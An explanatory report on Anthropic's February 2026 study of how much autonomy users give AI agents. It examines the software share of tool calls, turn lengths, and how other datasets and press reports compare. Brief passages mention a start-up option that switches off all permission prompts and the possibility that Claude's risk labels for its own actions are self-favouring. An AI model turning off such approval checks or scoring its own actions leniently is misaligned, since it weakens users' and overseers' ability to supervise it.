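# Anthropic's February 2026 study of what AI agents do and how independently they work

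## What did Anthropic report in February 2026?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* on 18 February 2026. It is a study of how people use AI agents and how much they leave the agents to do alone. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the individual actions that agents took through its public interface for developers, and that no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. It also found that the longest stretches of unattended work by Claude Code, its coding agent, had almost doubled in about three months, to more than 45 minutes.

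Anthropic defined an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A language model without tools can only reply in text. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent, and Anthropic picked a definition that it could apply to its own records, where tool use can be counted. The company notes that its definition fits two others. An older textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes an agent as something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a shorter one by the programmer Simon Willison says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

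### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose an online shop's checkout shows the wrong total whenever a customer enters a discount code. A developer opens Claude Code in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and asks it to fix the bug. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, part of the product's documentation, describes a cycle in which Claude Code gathers context, acts and checks the result, using each result to help choose the next step.

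In the shop's case, the cycle might start with Claude reading the file that calculates prices and editing a line in it. Claude then runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right answers. One test still fails because its expected answer takes the discount off before tax, while a note in the code puts the discount after tax. The files don't show which order the shop wants, so Claude stops and asks the developer. After the developer answers, Claude edits another line and reruns the tests. They pass, and Claude reports that it has finished.

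A tool call is one use of a tool. Claude read one file, made two edits and ran the tests twice, which makes five tool calls. A strict count gives six, because Claude Code also has a tool for asking the user questions (mentioned in *Choose a permission mode*, another page of Anthropic's documentation). A session is the whole piece of work, from the request to the final report.

A session consists of turns. In the study, a turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The shop's session had two turns. The first ended when Claude asked about tax, and the second ended when it completed the fix. If the developer had seen Claude editing the wrong file and pressed the Escape key, her interruption would have ended the turn. The minutes she spent looking up the shop's tax policy fell between turns, so they don't count toward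 the study's measure of how long Claude works unattended.

A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. The study does not list it among the reasons for a turn to end. The example in Anthropic's guide to permissions shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can say yes, say yes and not be asked about the same command again, or say no.

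Such prompts were the default when Anthropic gathered its data. The study says that users had to approve each action by hand, which is slightly too broad because reading files needed no approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from the following month, states the rule more exactly: "every file write and bash command asks for approval". A bash command is an instruction typed to the computer's operating system. The shop's developer would have seen four prompts, for two edits and two test runs, or three if she had chosen at the first test run not to be asked again about tests.

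Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways around this for users who found it tiresome: a sandbox, which is a sealed-off environment where the agent can do little damage, and a start-up option with "dangerously" in its name that switches off every permission prompt. The study uses "auto-approve" to mean that Claude Code acts without asking the user to approve each action. In August 2026, an automated check took over most approvals by default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The February figures on supervision describe the earlier arrangement, in which users who wanted fewer prompts had to take steps to reduce them.

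### What the study set out to learn

Twenty people wrote the study, with Miles McCain as first author and Deep Ganguli as last, and Anthropic published it as part of its societal impacts research. The researchers asked how much autonomy people grant agents, how that changes as people gain experience, which fields agents operate in, and whether agents' actions are risky.

Model developers can learn little of this from tests before a model's release. They can give a new model a hard programming task in a controlled setting and see whether it succeeds, but that doesn't tell them much about whether a paying user would hand over the same task, walk away while the model worked, or step in after two minutes. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, which depends on the model, the user and the product. The shop's developer gives Claude little autonomy by approving every edit,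 while a colleague who runs the same model with all approval prompts off and comes back after lunch gives it much more. In the study, Anthropic uses "autonomy" informally to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, without defining it precisely.

### Two sources of data

Anthropic had two views of its agents, and each lacks what the other has.

Other companies connect their own products to Claude through the public API (application programming interface). These may include a bank's customer service agent or a start-up's tool for sorting email. The researchers could study API requests from thousands of customers, but the requests arrive separately, and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of them belong to the same piece of work. If the shop's developer had built her own bug-fixing agent on the API, Anthropic could have examined any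 one of the five tool calls, together with the instructions and conversation that came with it. It could not have linked the five calls to the same repair, so it could not have worked out how long the whole repair took or how many questions it involved.

Anthropic built Claude Code, so it can link the requests in a session from start to finish. This let the researchers time turns, count interruptions, and compare new users with people who had already had hundreds of sessions. But the data covers a narrow range of work, because it comes from a single product that people overwhelmingly use to write software.

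The share of software engineering has to come from the API data, because a count of fields within a coding product would mostly find coding. Isolated tool calls can't show how long a session lasted, so the length of unattended work has to be measured in Claude Code. The study's two best-known results therefore describe different groups of agents. The study doesn't show how long a customer service agent on the API works unattended, and Anthropic warns that its strongest findings, which come from Claude Code, may not carry over to other products or fields.

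Both sources are also limited to Anthropic's own models and to late 2025 and early 2026. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers did not read through the underlying records. Instead, Claude sorted them by field, level of risk and degree of human involvement. Outsiders have no access to the records, so they can question the company's definitions and reasoning but cannot repeat its counts. Anthropic also sells the products it studied.

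### The main findings

- Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls on the public API, with business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce far behind.
- Between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.
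- People with more experience of Claude Code let it run without approvals in a larger share of their sessions (over 40%, against roughly 20% for newer users), and they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%.
- On complex tasks Claude stopped to ask a clarifying question more often than users interrupted it.
- Most actions on the public API carried little risk by Claude's own estimate, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

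Anthropic argues from these results that models can already handle more independence than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang, and that developers need better ways to monitor agents after release. It also advises lawmakers against requiring a person to approve every action, because experienced users move from approving single steps to watching and stepping in. This advice goes beyond the study's counts, which show how people behaved but not whether those who approve less and interrupt more catch the mistakes that matter.

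### How the press reported it

Technology news sites mostly led with software. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* drew the sharpest contrast. CIO's *AI agents popular for programming* (2026), published a week after the study in a magazine for corporate IT managers, and TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* also emphasized software. The Decoder's headline overstates the finding, because a little over half of the tool calls fall outside software engineering, though no other single field is large. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, in a newsletter for AI engineers, made a similar mistake in claiming that "most usage is coding". It also presented the smaller fields on the chart as likely next targets for people who build agents.

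Some reports also made the claim broader. CIO wrote that software development accounts for nearly half of all agent-based activity, but the study had measured tool calls on one company's API. The Decoder used much the same phrase in its introduction and gave the narrower wording later in the article.

The press reported the 45-minute figure less carefully. TechRadar said that Claude Code was working autonomously for over 45 minutes, compared with under 25 three months before, but did not mention that only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long. A reader would take 45 minutes for the usual length of a job, when half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds. The same article twice wrongly attributed the study to OpenAI. CIO did specify that the figure came from the longest sessions, and The Decoder gave both the median and the percentile.

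Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* led instead with the agents' growing independence and attributed it to users' trust. The study suggests trust as one cause, along with more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product, but it did not measure how much each contributed.

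## What does "half of tool calls" measure?

The figure in those headlines is the share of tool calls on Anthropic's public API that belonged to software projects around the turn of 2026, which was about half. Several news reports turned this into a share of users or of everything that agents do, but neither follows from it.

### From a million calls to a chart

Anthropic started with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. For any one job, the sample might include the call an agent made to open a file but not the edits and tests that followed.

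A request to open a file is hard to interpret by itself, so Claude, which classified the calls, read each one with its context. This included the system prompt (the standing instructions a company writes for its agent) and the conversation up to that point. For an agent fixing the online shop's checkout, the system prompt might describe a programming assistant, and the conversation would contain the developer's complaint about discount codes. Claude would then have good reason to choose software engineering over e-commerce. When the context didn't make the category clear, Claude could choose a label such as "not inferable" or "other".

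Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy, and the researchers grouped similar actions into clusters. One cluster contained calls that put bug fixes onto live websites, and another contained calls that fetched patients' medical records. Anthropic's system dropped any cluster with too few distinct calls or too few customers. This is a common privacy rule, because a detailed description of a rare task could expose the company behind it. The study's map of risk and autonomy therefore omits anything that only a handful of customers do with Claude. The chart of fields probably lost little or nothing, because a field as broad as finance would easily meet these minimums.

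The researchers couldn't read customers' records, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. The prompts and the details of these checks are in a separate appendix. In the main text, they don't report how often Claude chose the right field.

Anthropic has since run a 2026 pilot in which it analyzed its data for research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Each analysis covered about 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, or from Claude Code. The pilot excluded API customers, so its results can't be used to check the software figure.

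### The other half of the calls

Anthropic's text gives only rounded figures for software and the smaller fields, but two business blogs reported more exact values from the study. SMEPilot's *AI agents are coming to back-office operations* (2026), written for small British firms, has the longer list. SaaStr's *AI agents in sales and finance aren't behind, they're just next* gives the same values for software, sales and finance, and adds one for legal work.

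| Field | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 49.7% |
| Back-office automation | 9.1% |
| Sales and customer records | 4.3% |
| Finance | 4.0% |
| Business intelligence, including data analysis | 3.5% |
| Customer service | 2.2% |
| E-commerce | 1.3% |
| Legal | 0.9% |

These eight fields add up to 75%. The remaining quarter presumably belongs to other small fields and to calls that Claude couldn't place.

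Back-office automation, which SMEPilot describes as work like processing invoices and handling documents, accounts for 9.1%, more than twice the share of the next-largest field. That makes it an exception to the general impression that everything outside software is tiny. Anthropic's text doesn't mention it.

Software also stands out because the chart counts it as one field but splits office work into several. Back-office automation, sales, finance, business intelligence, customer service and e-commerce together make up 24.4% of the calls. If Anthropic had grouped them as "business operations", software's share would have been twice that of the next-largest field instead of more than five times.

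Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude at work, shows the reverse effect. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), sorted usage by the detailed tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Coding had grown as a share of API traffic, but it was spread across so many of these tasks that the ten most common tasks held roughly the same share as before, and API use looked no more concentrated by that measure.

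### Is Claude Code in the sample?

The study doesn't state whether the API sample includes traffic from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. If Claude Code had produced 30 of every 100 sampled calls, all of them coding, then coding would make up only 19.7 of the other 70, or 28%. Most of the coding calls in the headline figure would then come from one Anthropic product rather than from the thousands of customers who build their own agents.

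The wording suggests that the researchers left Claude Code out. They treat it and the API as separate sources, and could link requests into sessions only for Claude Code. But Anthropic's other publications use similar terms differently. The March Economic Index counted Claude Code as part of Anthropic's "first-party API", and reported that it had grown to a large share of the traffic sampled there from 5 to 12 February 2026, just before the autonomy study appeared. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) listed Claude Code and the first-party API as separate categories. The autonomy study uses the term "public API", and its main text doesn't explain how that relates to either usage.

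Coding tools made by other companies probably count, at least in part. A firm whose programming assistant sends requests to Anthropic is an ordinary API customer, and nothing in the study suggests that the researchers removed such firms. However, companies can also get Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, and the June report defines first-party traffic as requests routed directly through Anthropic. If the autonomy study used the same definition, it missed agents that reach Claude through those providers.

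Anthropic's sample could include or exclude large volumes of coding. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of coding agents' work on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. It consists almost entirely of runs by GitHub's own Copilot agent, and a Claude model powered 56.4% of the sessions. Whether Anthropic's sample included this kind of work depends on how GitHub's requests reached Claude.

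### Ten coding runs and ninety others

Even with the boundaries settled, a share of calls would differ from a share of jobs. Suppose agents carry out 100 jobs. Ten are coding jobs that take 90 tool calls each. The other ninety, such as answering a customer's question about a late parcel, take ten calls each. Coding therefore produces 900 calls, and so do the other jobs combined. A researcher who sampled calls at random would find that coding accounts for about half of them, although only one job in ten was coding.

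The numbers are invented, but a coding run could plausibly include 90 calls. SyFI, a research group at the University of Washington, has published records of 8,058 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These sessions contain 743,819 tool calls, or about 92 per session, though they come from only 52 users. The much larger *AgentLogs* dataset averages 45.6 calls per session.

If coding makes up half of all calls, and the average coding run takes *k* times as many calls as the average other run, coding's share of runs is 1/(1 + *k*). In the invented example, *k* is 9, so the share is 10%. If coding runs match the *AgentLogs* average and other runs average ten calls, *k* is about 4.6 and the share is 18%. If all runs were equally long, the share would be 50%.

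Anthropic can't calculate *k* for its API without linking calls into runs. The researchers acknowledge that their method gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, such as software work with its repeated file edits. So coding's share of deployments is probably below half, but how far below is hard to say because some agents outside software also make calls all day. One of the study's clusters consists of agents that watch a company's email and alert staff to urgent messages.

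The number of calls also depends on how programmers design an agent's tools. In *AgentLogs*, file operations such as viewing, editing and searching made up 39.9% of calls, and typed commands another 37.4%. Many of these steps are small. If a developer combined five calls that each read one file into a single call, the agent would do the same work with a fifth as many calls for that step.

Counting users would give another answer. TechRadar wrote that developers use Claude far more than people in customer service, sales, finance or e-commerce do. The data can't support this, because one programmer's agent may make more calls in a morning than a sales team's agent makes in a week. SMEPilot made a similar mistake when it wrote that the 9.1% for back-office automation represents thousands of businesses, because a few large firms could account for most of those calls.

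The main text doesn't report what share of Anthropic's customers have agents in each field. The company could probably have calculated this, since its privacy filter depends on knowing how many customers contributed to each cluster. That figure would give a hobbyist the same weight as a bank, but it would be closer to what many readers took the 50% to mean.

The choice of unit also affects other research on agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found that software accounts for 67% of published agent tools but 90% of downloads.

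The number of tool calls is an even weaker measure of the work's value. Looking up a file name and sending a customer a refund each count as one call. Work done without tools isn't counted, so if a publisher used the API to translate a novel and Claude returned the text directly, the translation would not appear in the chart.

For some purposes, though, calls are the right thing to count. Suppose a fault in the model spoils one action in a million, whatever the field. The damage will occur most often in the fields with the most actions, which may not be the fields with the most users or runs.

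### Small sampling error, unknown labeling error

With nearly a million calls in the sample, sampling error is small. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* items is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 0.1 percentage points for *p* = 0.497 and *n* = 998,481. If Claude had labeled every call correctly, the true share among all the calls in that period would almost certainly be between 49.6% and 49.8%. Anthropic reports a looser bound, with uncertainty below 0.5% for every field.

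Labeling mistakes can cause a larger error than sampling does, and a larger sample doesn't correct them. If Claude mislabeled 5% of the calls from other fields as software and never made the opposite mistake, a reported share of 49.7% would correspond to a true share of about 47.1%. That gap is more than 25 times the margin of error from sampling.

Mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out, but they may not be balanced. When the researchers checked another of Claude's labels, whether a person was involved in an action, they found that Claude sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was, while its labels of no involvement were nearly always correct.

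A similar imbalance could inflate software's share, because agents in other fields also write code. An agent may match a company's invoices to its payments by writing and running a short program. Claude should usually be able to identify this as accounting from the system prompt and conversation, but long technical exchanges could obscure the purpose. Other cases may have no right answer. For example, some agents in the study enter machine learning models in data science competitions, and this work could reasonably count as software engineering or data analysis. The classification then depends on the instructions the researchers gave the classifier.

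Claude was also labeling its own actions. Calling its work software instead of sales would do little to make Claude look better, so bias in its own favor seems a smaller worry here than it would be for risk scores. Claude is more likely to have repeated its own mistakes. If it misunderstood an unusual instruction as the agent, it could misunderstand it again as the classifier. Labels from another company's model, or from people reading the records of customers who had consented, would be a more independent check.

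In the June Economic Index, Anthropic called accurate classification of Claude's work "a moving target." It expected AIs to deal with one another more and more, perhaps in ways that people and simple classifiers can't follow.

### One company's traffic over one winter

All the calls came from Anthropic's models. If programmers prefer Claude to its competitors more strongly than other customers do, coding will make up a larger share of activity on the company's API than in the market as a whole. The GitHub data is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Claude powered 56.4% of the sessions there and OpenAI's GPT models 17.5%, with the model unknown for about a quarter. Those shares may partly reflect the options and default settings that GitHub offered, and they don't show which models sales or finance teams choose.

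The study also apparently left out some of Anthropic's own agents. The researchers used data from the public API and Claude Code, and describe none from Cowork, a newer Anthropic product that offers agents to people who don't program. Office work done in Cowork would not count toward the non-software half of the chart. API data can also be incomplete. For a September 2025 report, Anthropic analyzed only "a large fraction" of its first-party API traffic.

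The sample also mixes real work with tests, although SaaStr described it as nearly a million "real production tool calls". The researchers say their classifications don't separate live use from evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Several of the riskiest clusters looked to them like security tests. A company that runs its coding agent through thousands of practice problems before a release could add many calls to the software total without doing any work for customers.

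The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, when the mix of uses was changing. According to Anthropic, the shares of first-party API traffic devoted to automated sales outreach and to automated trading and market monitoring each at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, though both started small. SMEPilot wrote that the non-software half of agent use is growing, but the autonomy study gives only one set of shares for the whole period and no earlier figure for comparison.

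## Do other data show the same concentration in software, and is it spreading?

Most other researchers who have counted agents' work also found that software or computing was the largest category. Its share ranges from under a third to nine-tenths, depending on the product and on what the researchers counted. Data that follow one product over time show agents spreading into other work during 2026, though software still makes up most of what people do with coding agents.

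### What 177,000 published tools are for

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied the tools that developers publish for agents running on any company's model. The tools all follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024 for connecting AI models to other software. A programmer writes a small program called a server, which might offer agents one tool for listing calendar meetings and another for adding them. Any agent that supports MCP can use both tools, so nobody has to write a separate calendar connection for each agent.

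Stein collected 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub and from Smithery, an online directory of servers. Stein then removed duplicates, candidates that had attracted no interest on GitHub, and candidates that were not servers with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

A language model then matched each tool to a task in O*NET, as Anthropic does for its Economic Index. O*NET has 18,796 task descriptions, too many for the model to read at once, so it chose one of 12 broad areas of work, then a narrower group, then a single task. Stein relies mostly on the 12 broad areas because the finer matches were less reliable. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's choice of area 78% of the time. Their agreement with one another was only modest (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect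 agreement), which suggests that even experts find the areas hard to tell apart.

Software and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools. This category is broader than "software engineering" in Anthropic's chart because it also includes tools for search and computer security. Business management, finance and customer service come second with 18%, followed by scientific research with 5%. When Stein counts server downloads instead, IT's share rises to 90%, and the share for business, finance and customer service falls to 5%.

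Part of that gap comes from the source of the download counts. Stein took them from NPM and PyPI, two sites from which programmers install code packages, and could match counts to only 3,854 servers. Programmers typically download a server when they set up a coding agent on a new machine and add the server to it. An office worker who switches on a ready-made calendar connection in Claude's chat app downloads nothing, and neither does someone whose agent reaches a server over the internet. In Smithery's figures, which are based on uses and include such remote servers, IT's share was 80% for the first eight months of 2025. The rest of the gap probably reflects popularity, because anyone can publish a tool for an obscure business task, but few people may want it.

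Downloads also don't show how much a server is used, since a programmer may install one and never use it, or install it once and have an agent call it thousands of times. Stein treats downloads as a sign of interest and warns that they may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

The same caution applies to Stein's finding that agents increasingly have tools for acting. Stein sorted tools by whether they read information, analyze it, or change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that make changes rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading email and one for sending it, a download adds equally to both, even if the agent never sends anything. The figures therefore show what people equip their agents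 to do, and the share of agents' actual calls that change something could be quite different.

Much of the increase came from general tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. An agent can use the same browser tool to test a website or book a flight, so as these tools spread, tool counts become a weaker measure of which fields agents work in. Specialized tools outside software also became more common. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

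### Tokens, queries and conversations

Stein also sorted figures from several AI platforms into the US government's occupational groups. Programming belongs to the "Computer and Mathematical" group, which also covers data scientists and IT support staff. Two of the platforms are new to this comparison. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose agent can carry out tasks on websites, such as booking a flight.

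| Data | What researchers counted | Period | Share for software or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | Downloads | Nov 2024 to Feb 2026 | 90% |
| Smithery | Uses of servers | Jan to Aug 2025 | 80% |
| MCP tools | Published tools | Nov 2024 to Feb 2026 | 67% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | May to Nov 2025 | 58% |
| Anthropic's API (Economic Index) | Conversations | Nov 2025 | 51.7% |
| Anthropic's API (autonomy study) | Tool calls | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 49.7% |
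| Claude.ai | Conversations | Nov 2025 | 36% |
| Perplexity's Comet | Queries | Jul to Oct 2025 | 30.4% |

When Perplexity's queries are sorted by occupation, which gives the 30.4% in the table, computing is the largest of the groups that Stein lists. The data look like an exception when sorted by topic, because productivity and learning come first, and researchers often cite them as evidence that agents are not mainly for programmers. The two results are compatible, because a programmer who asks Comet to tidy her inbox is counted under productivity by topic and under computing by occupation.

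OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This favors programming, because a coding request may include thousands of lines from existing files, while a customer's question about a parcel takes a sentence or two. OpenRouter's figure also isn't specific to agents. Tool calling accounted for only about 15% of its tokens by late 2025, and role-playing with chatbots accounted for 17%.

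The clearest measure of how much computing's share depends on the product comes from Anthropic, which used the same occupational groups for its API and Claude.ai in November 2025. Computing made up 51.7% of API conversations and 36% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), which counted Claude Code as API traffic, reports that computing's share of the API grew by 14% between August 2025 and February 2026, while its share of Claude.ai shrank by 18%. Anthropic attributes this partly to people moving their coding from the chat app to Claude Code. To that extent, the API share rose because programmers changed tools, and coding overall may not have grown faster than other work.

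How researchers define the categories can affect the results as much as which product they study. In February 2026, computing tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. In the June edition, Anthropic classified conversations by what Claude produced, and code and other technical work made up about a sixth. The June figure includes Cowork and a later group of users, which may explain some of the drop. The change in method could also lower the share, because a person who asks why a program keeps crashing has a computing task but may receive an explanation, which the June method would not count as code.

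Two averages can differ widely even for the same product and category of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's data to compare how much text people generated with Codex and with ChatGPT. Among legal staff at OpenAI's business customers, the average person generated 1.9% of their text with Codex, but Codex produced 17.6% of the group's text because the few who used it used it heavily. Someone could therefore cite the same data to describe legal work as almost untouched by agents or as well on the way to adopting them.

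Differences like these could account for the whole range from 30% to 90%. No one has measured the same agents in all of these units, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the unit and how much from the product. Software's lead is better supported than any single percentage, because computing is the largest identified occupational group in the OpenRouter, Anthropic and Perplexity data, even though computing jobs make up only about 4% of US employment.

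### How work in Claude Code changed over seven months

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, published in June 2026, provides the best evidence of change. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Because it counts sessions, long coding jobs don't get the extra weight they had in the February figure. It includes only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with Claude, and excludes automated runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

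A Claude model read each session's transcript and picked which of nine "work modes" best described the session's purpose. Four involve working directly on code: building something new, fixing something broken, testing, and directing other agents or automated processes. A fifth is operating software, such as putting a new version of a website online or monitoring a system. Two more are understanding an existing system and planning a change to it. The last two are analyzing data and writing documents or presentations, where any code is only a means to an end.

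Anthropic checked these labels against automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions the model had labeled as creating or modifying code did show changes. The records help confirm that coding took place, but they can't confirm that the model correctly distinguished fixing code from building it.

Over the whole period, building accounted for 25% of sessions, fixing for 26%, and testing and directing agents for 5%. Operating software made up 17%, understanding and planning 14%, and data analysis and writing 13%. The mix shifted considerably along the way:

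- Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%.
- Operating software rose from 14% to 21%.
- Data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to about 20%.

Only the increase in data analysis and writing suggests a move beyond software, since a developer who switches from asking Claude to fix a server to asking it to run one is still doing software work. If every mode except analysis and writing counts as software, software's share of sessions fell from about 90% to about 80%. Even that drop may overstate the spread, because programmers also write reports and analyze data.

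Fixing fell as a share of sessions, but the number of fixing sessions may well have grown. If people ran 100 sessions in October and 300 in April, fixing would have risen from 33 sessions to 57. Anthropic also released two stronger models during the period, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Better models may leave fewer bugs, or may find and repair their own mistakes in a session that counts as building. Either change would reduce the share of fixing even if nobody took up a new kind of work.

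### When a lawyer uses a coding tool

Anthropic separately estimated users' occupations from clues such as file names, technical vocabulary and the documents people mentioned. It could do so in about 70% of sessions. Computing was the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts, design and media. Management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software.

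The classifier was instructed not to infer from coding alone that someone works as a programmer. In Anthropic's example, a lawyer builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts. The session is classified under a legal occupation, although the work is mostly software. Its work mode would presumably be building.

OpenAI's method could give yet another answer. Johnston and colleagues had a model label each Codex request as software development, other work or personal use, then gave each person their most frequent label from the previous 30 days. A lawyer who used Codex mainly to write scripts would count as a developer. Such cases may be uncommon. When the researchers compared the labels with job titles for a small sample of employees, more than 90% of sales staff were labelled as general knowledge workers. But people in other jobs often do some software work. According to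 OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), engineering or coding accounted for over a quarter of what the company's own business staff did with Codex.

Agents can spread in two ways, which a single percentage for software doesn't distinguish. Programmers can give agents work other than code, or people in other jobs can start producing code with them. The second would raise software's share of activity even as the users became more varied. The June report gives some reason to expect this, because people outside software did nearly as well as programmers. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in computing jobs ended in what Anthropic calls verified success, compared with 29% for everyone else. Verified success means Claude judged that the person had achieved their goal and that the transcript held firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit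 confirmation.

### New users at OpenAI's customers and in universities

Codex had more than five times as many weekly users in June 2026 as in January, and non-developers were the fastest-growing group. OpenAI reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers grew 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on business accounts. Multiples this large partly reflect a small starting number, so non-developers may still be a small share of users. Software tasks remained the most common uses on both types of account, and Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) also described software as Codex's core use.

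The researchers also based the labels on what people did in the month before 11 June 2026. Someone who wrote code with Codex in 2025 and has since switched to drafting memos appears to count as a non-developer throughout, so the growth figures don't separate new kinds of users from existing users who changed what they do.

In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the share of surveyed quantitative social scientists who regularly used coding agents doubled from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. Quantitative social scientists often write code already, so they are closer to programmers than most office workers are. Anthropic described its opening survey of 1,260 researchers as unrepresentative, and the project also gave 400 researchers free access to Claude Code, so the doubling may overstate how quickly the field as a whole has changed.

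Use also varied within the social sciences. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more* reported that economists had the highest rate of use in the opening survey, at 39%. It also reported that researchers in the survey with typically male names used coding agents more than twice as often as those with typically female names, even within the same disciplines and career stages.

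Researchers seem to use coding agents largely for data analysis. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions. Like the lawyer's script, much of that work probably belongs to both software and another field.

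### Why software came first

One explanation is that software gives an agent unusually good feedback. In the example of the shop's checkout, Claude ran the tests and saw a failure before the developer looked at anything. An agent that drafts a letter to an angry customer gets no comparable signal, and a person has to read the letter to judge it. Johnston and colleagues also describe the results of software work as "comparatively easy to verify".

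Ease of checking also affects which abilities AI companies measure and improve. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks, or standard tests, to US occupations and found that most were in computing. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They think this is because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and to score automatically. Developers train agents on such tasks too, so agents may have become good at programming partly because programming was easy to grade.

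Easy checking can't be the whole explanation. A short program can check whether a company's payments match its invoices, yet finance and back-office automation were far behind software in Anthropic's February study. Other obstacles may matter more in accounting. A payment to the wrong supplier is harder to reverse than a change to a file, which programmers can usually undo within seconds, so companies restrict access to their accounts.

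Anthropic's explanation, according to The Decoder, is that software developers were the first to build and use agents at scale. Programmers could also build the tools their agents lacked, whereas until recently an accountant who wanted to connect an agent to the firm's bookkeeping system would have had to wait for someone else to write the connection. Programmers increasingly used coding agents to write these tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new MCP servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, and most of the AI-assisted servers involved Claude Code.

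Software's early lead can also last because people take up agents from their colleagues. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company introduced Claude Code and a similar tool from GitHub in early 2026. First use spread mainly through social networks, and engineers who already coded a lot were more likely to keep using the tools. The study covers only engineers, so it doesn't measure how much agents do elsewhere in Microsoft. But if people take up agents after seeing colleagues use them, a sales team where nobody uses them may go without them for some time.

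The products favored programmers. Claude Code began in February 2025 as a program for the terminal, and OpenAI also originally designed Codex for software development. Desktop apps for the two arrived only in 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Perplexity put its agent in a web browser, which almost everyone knows how to use, and Perplexity's data show the lowest share for computing of any agent in the table. This fits the idea that design determines who uses an agent, though companies may also have built for programmers first because agents already worked best for them.

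The social science experiment is more direct evidence that access matters, because Anthropic chose at random who received Claude Code. Researchers who got two free months were more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%), analyzing it (42% against 35%) and checking whether their results held up under different assumptions (39% against 28%). The work was the same in both groups and equally easy to check. After six months, the researchers with access had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers.

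The change was faster among OpenAI's own staff. In January 2026, engineers there already generated more than half of their AI text with Codex, while the legal and recruiting departments hardly used it. Codex's share in those departments reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, as the tools improved and the company ran training sessions. Legal work did not become much easier to test in those four months, so better products and encouragement from the employer are more likely causes. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread beyond its engineers. Both companies sell agents and have staff who know them well, and OpenAI sets no limit on how much its employees use them. A law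 firm that pays for each use and has confidential files to protect will probably move more slowly.

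## Is Claude working on its own for longer?

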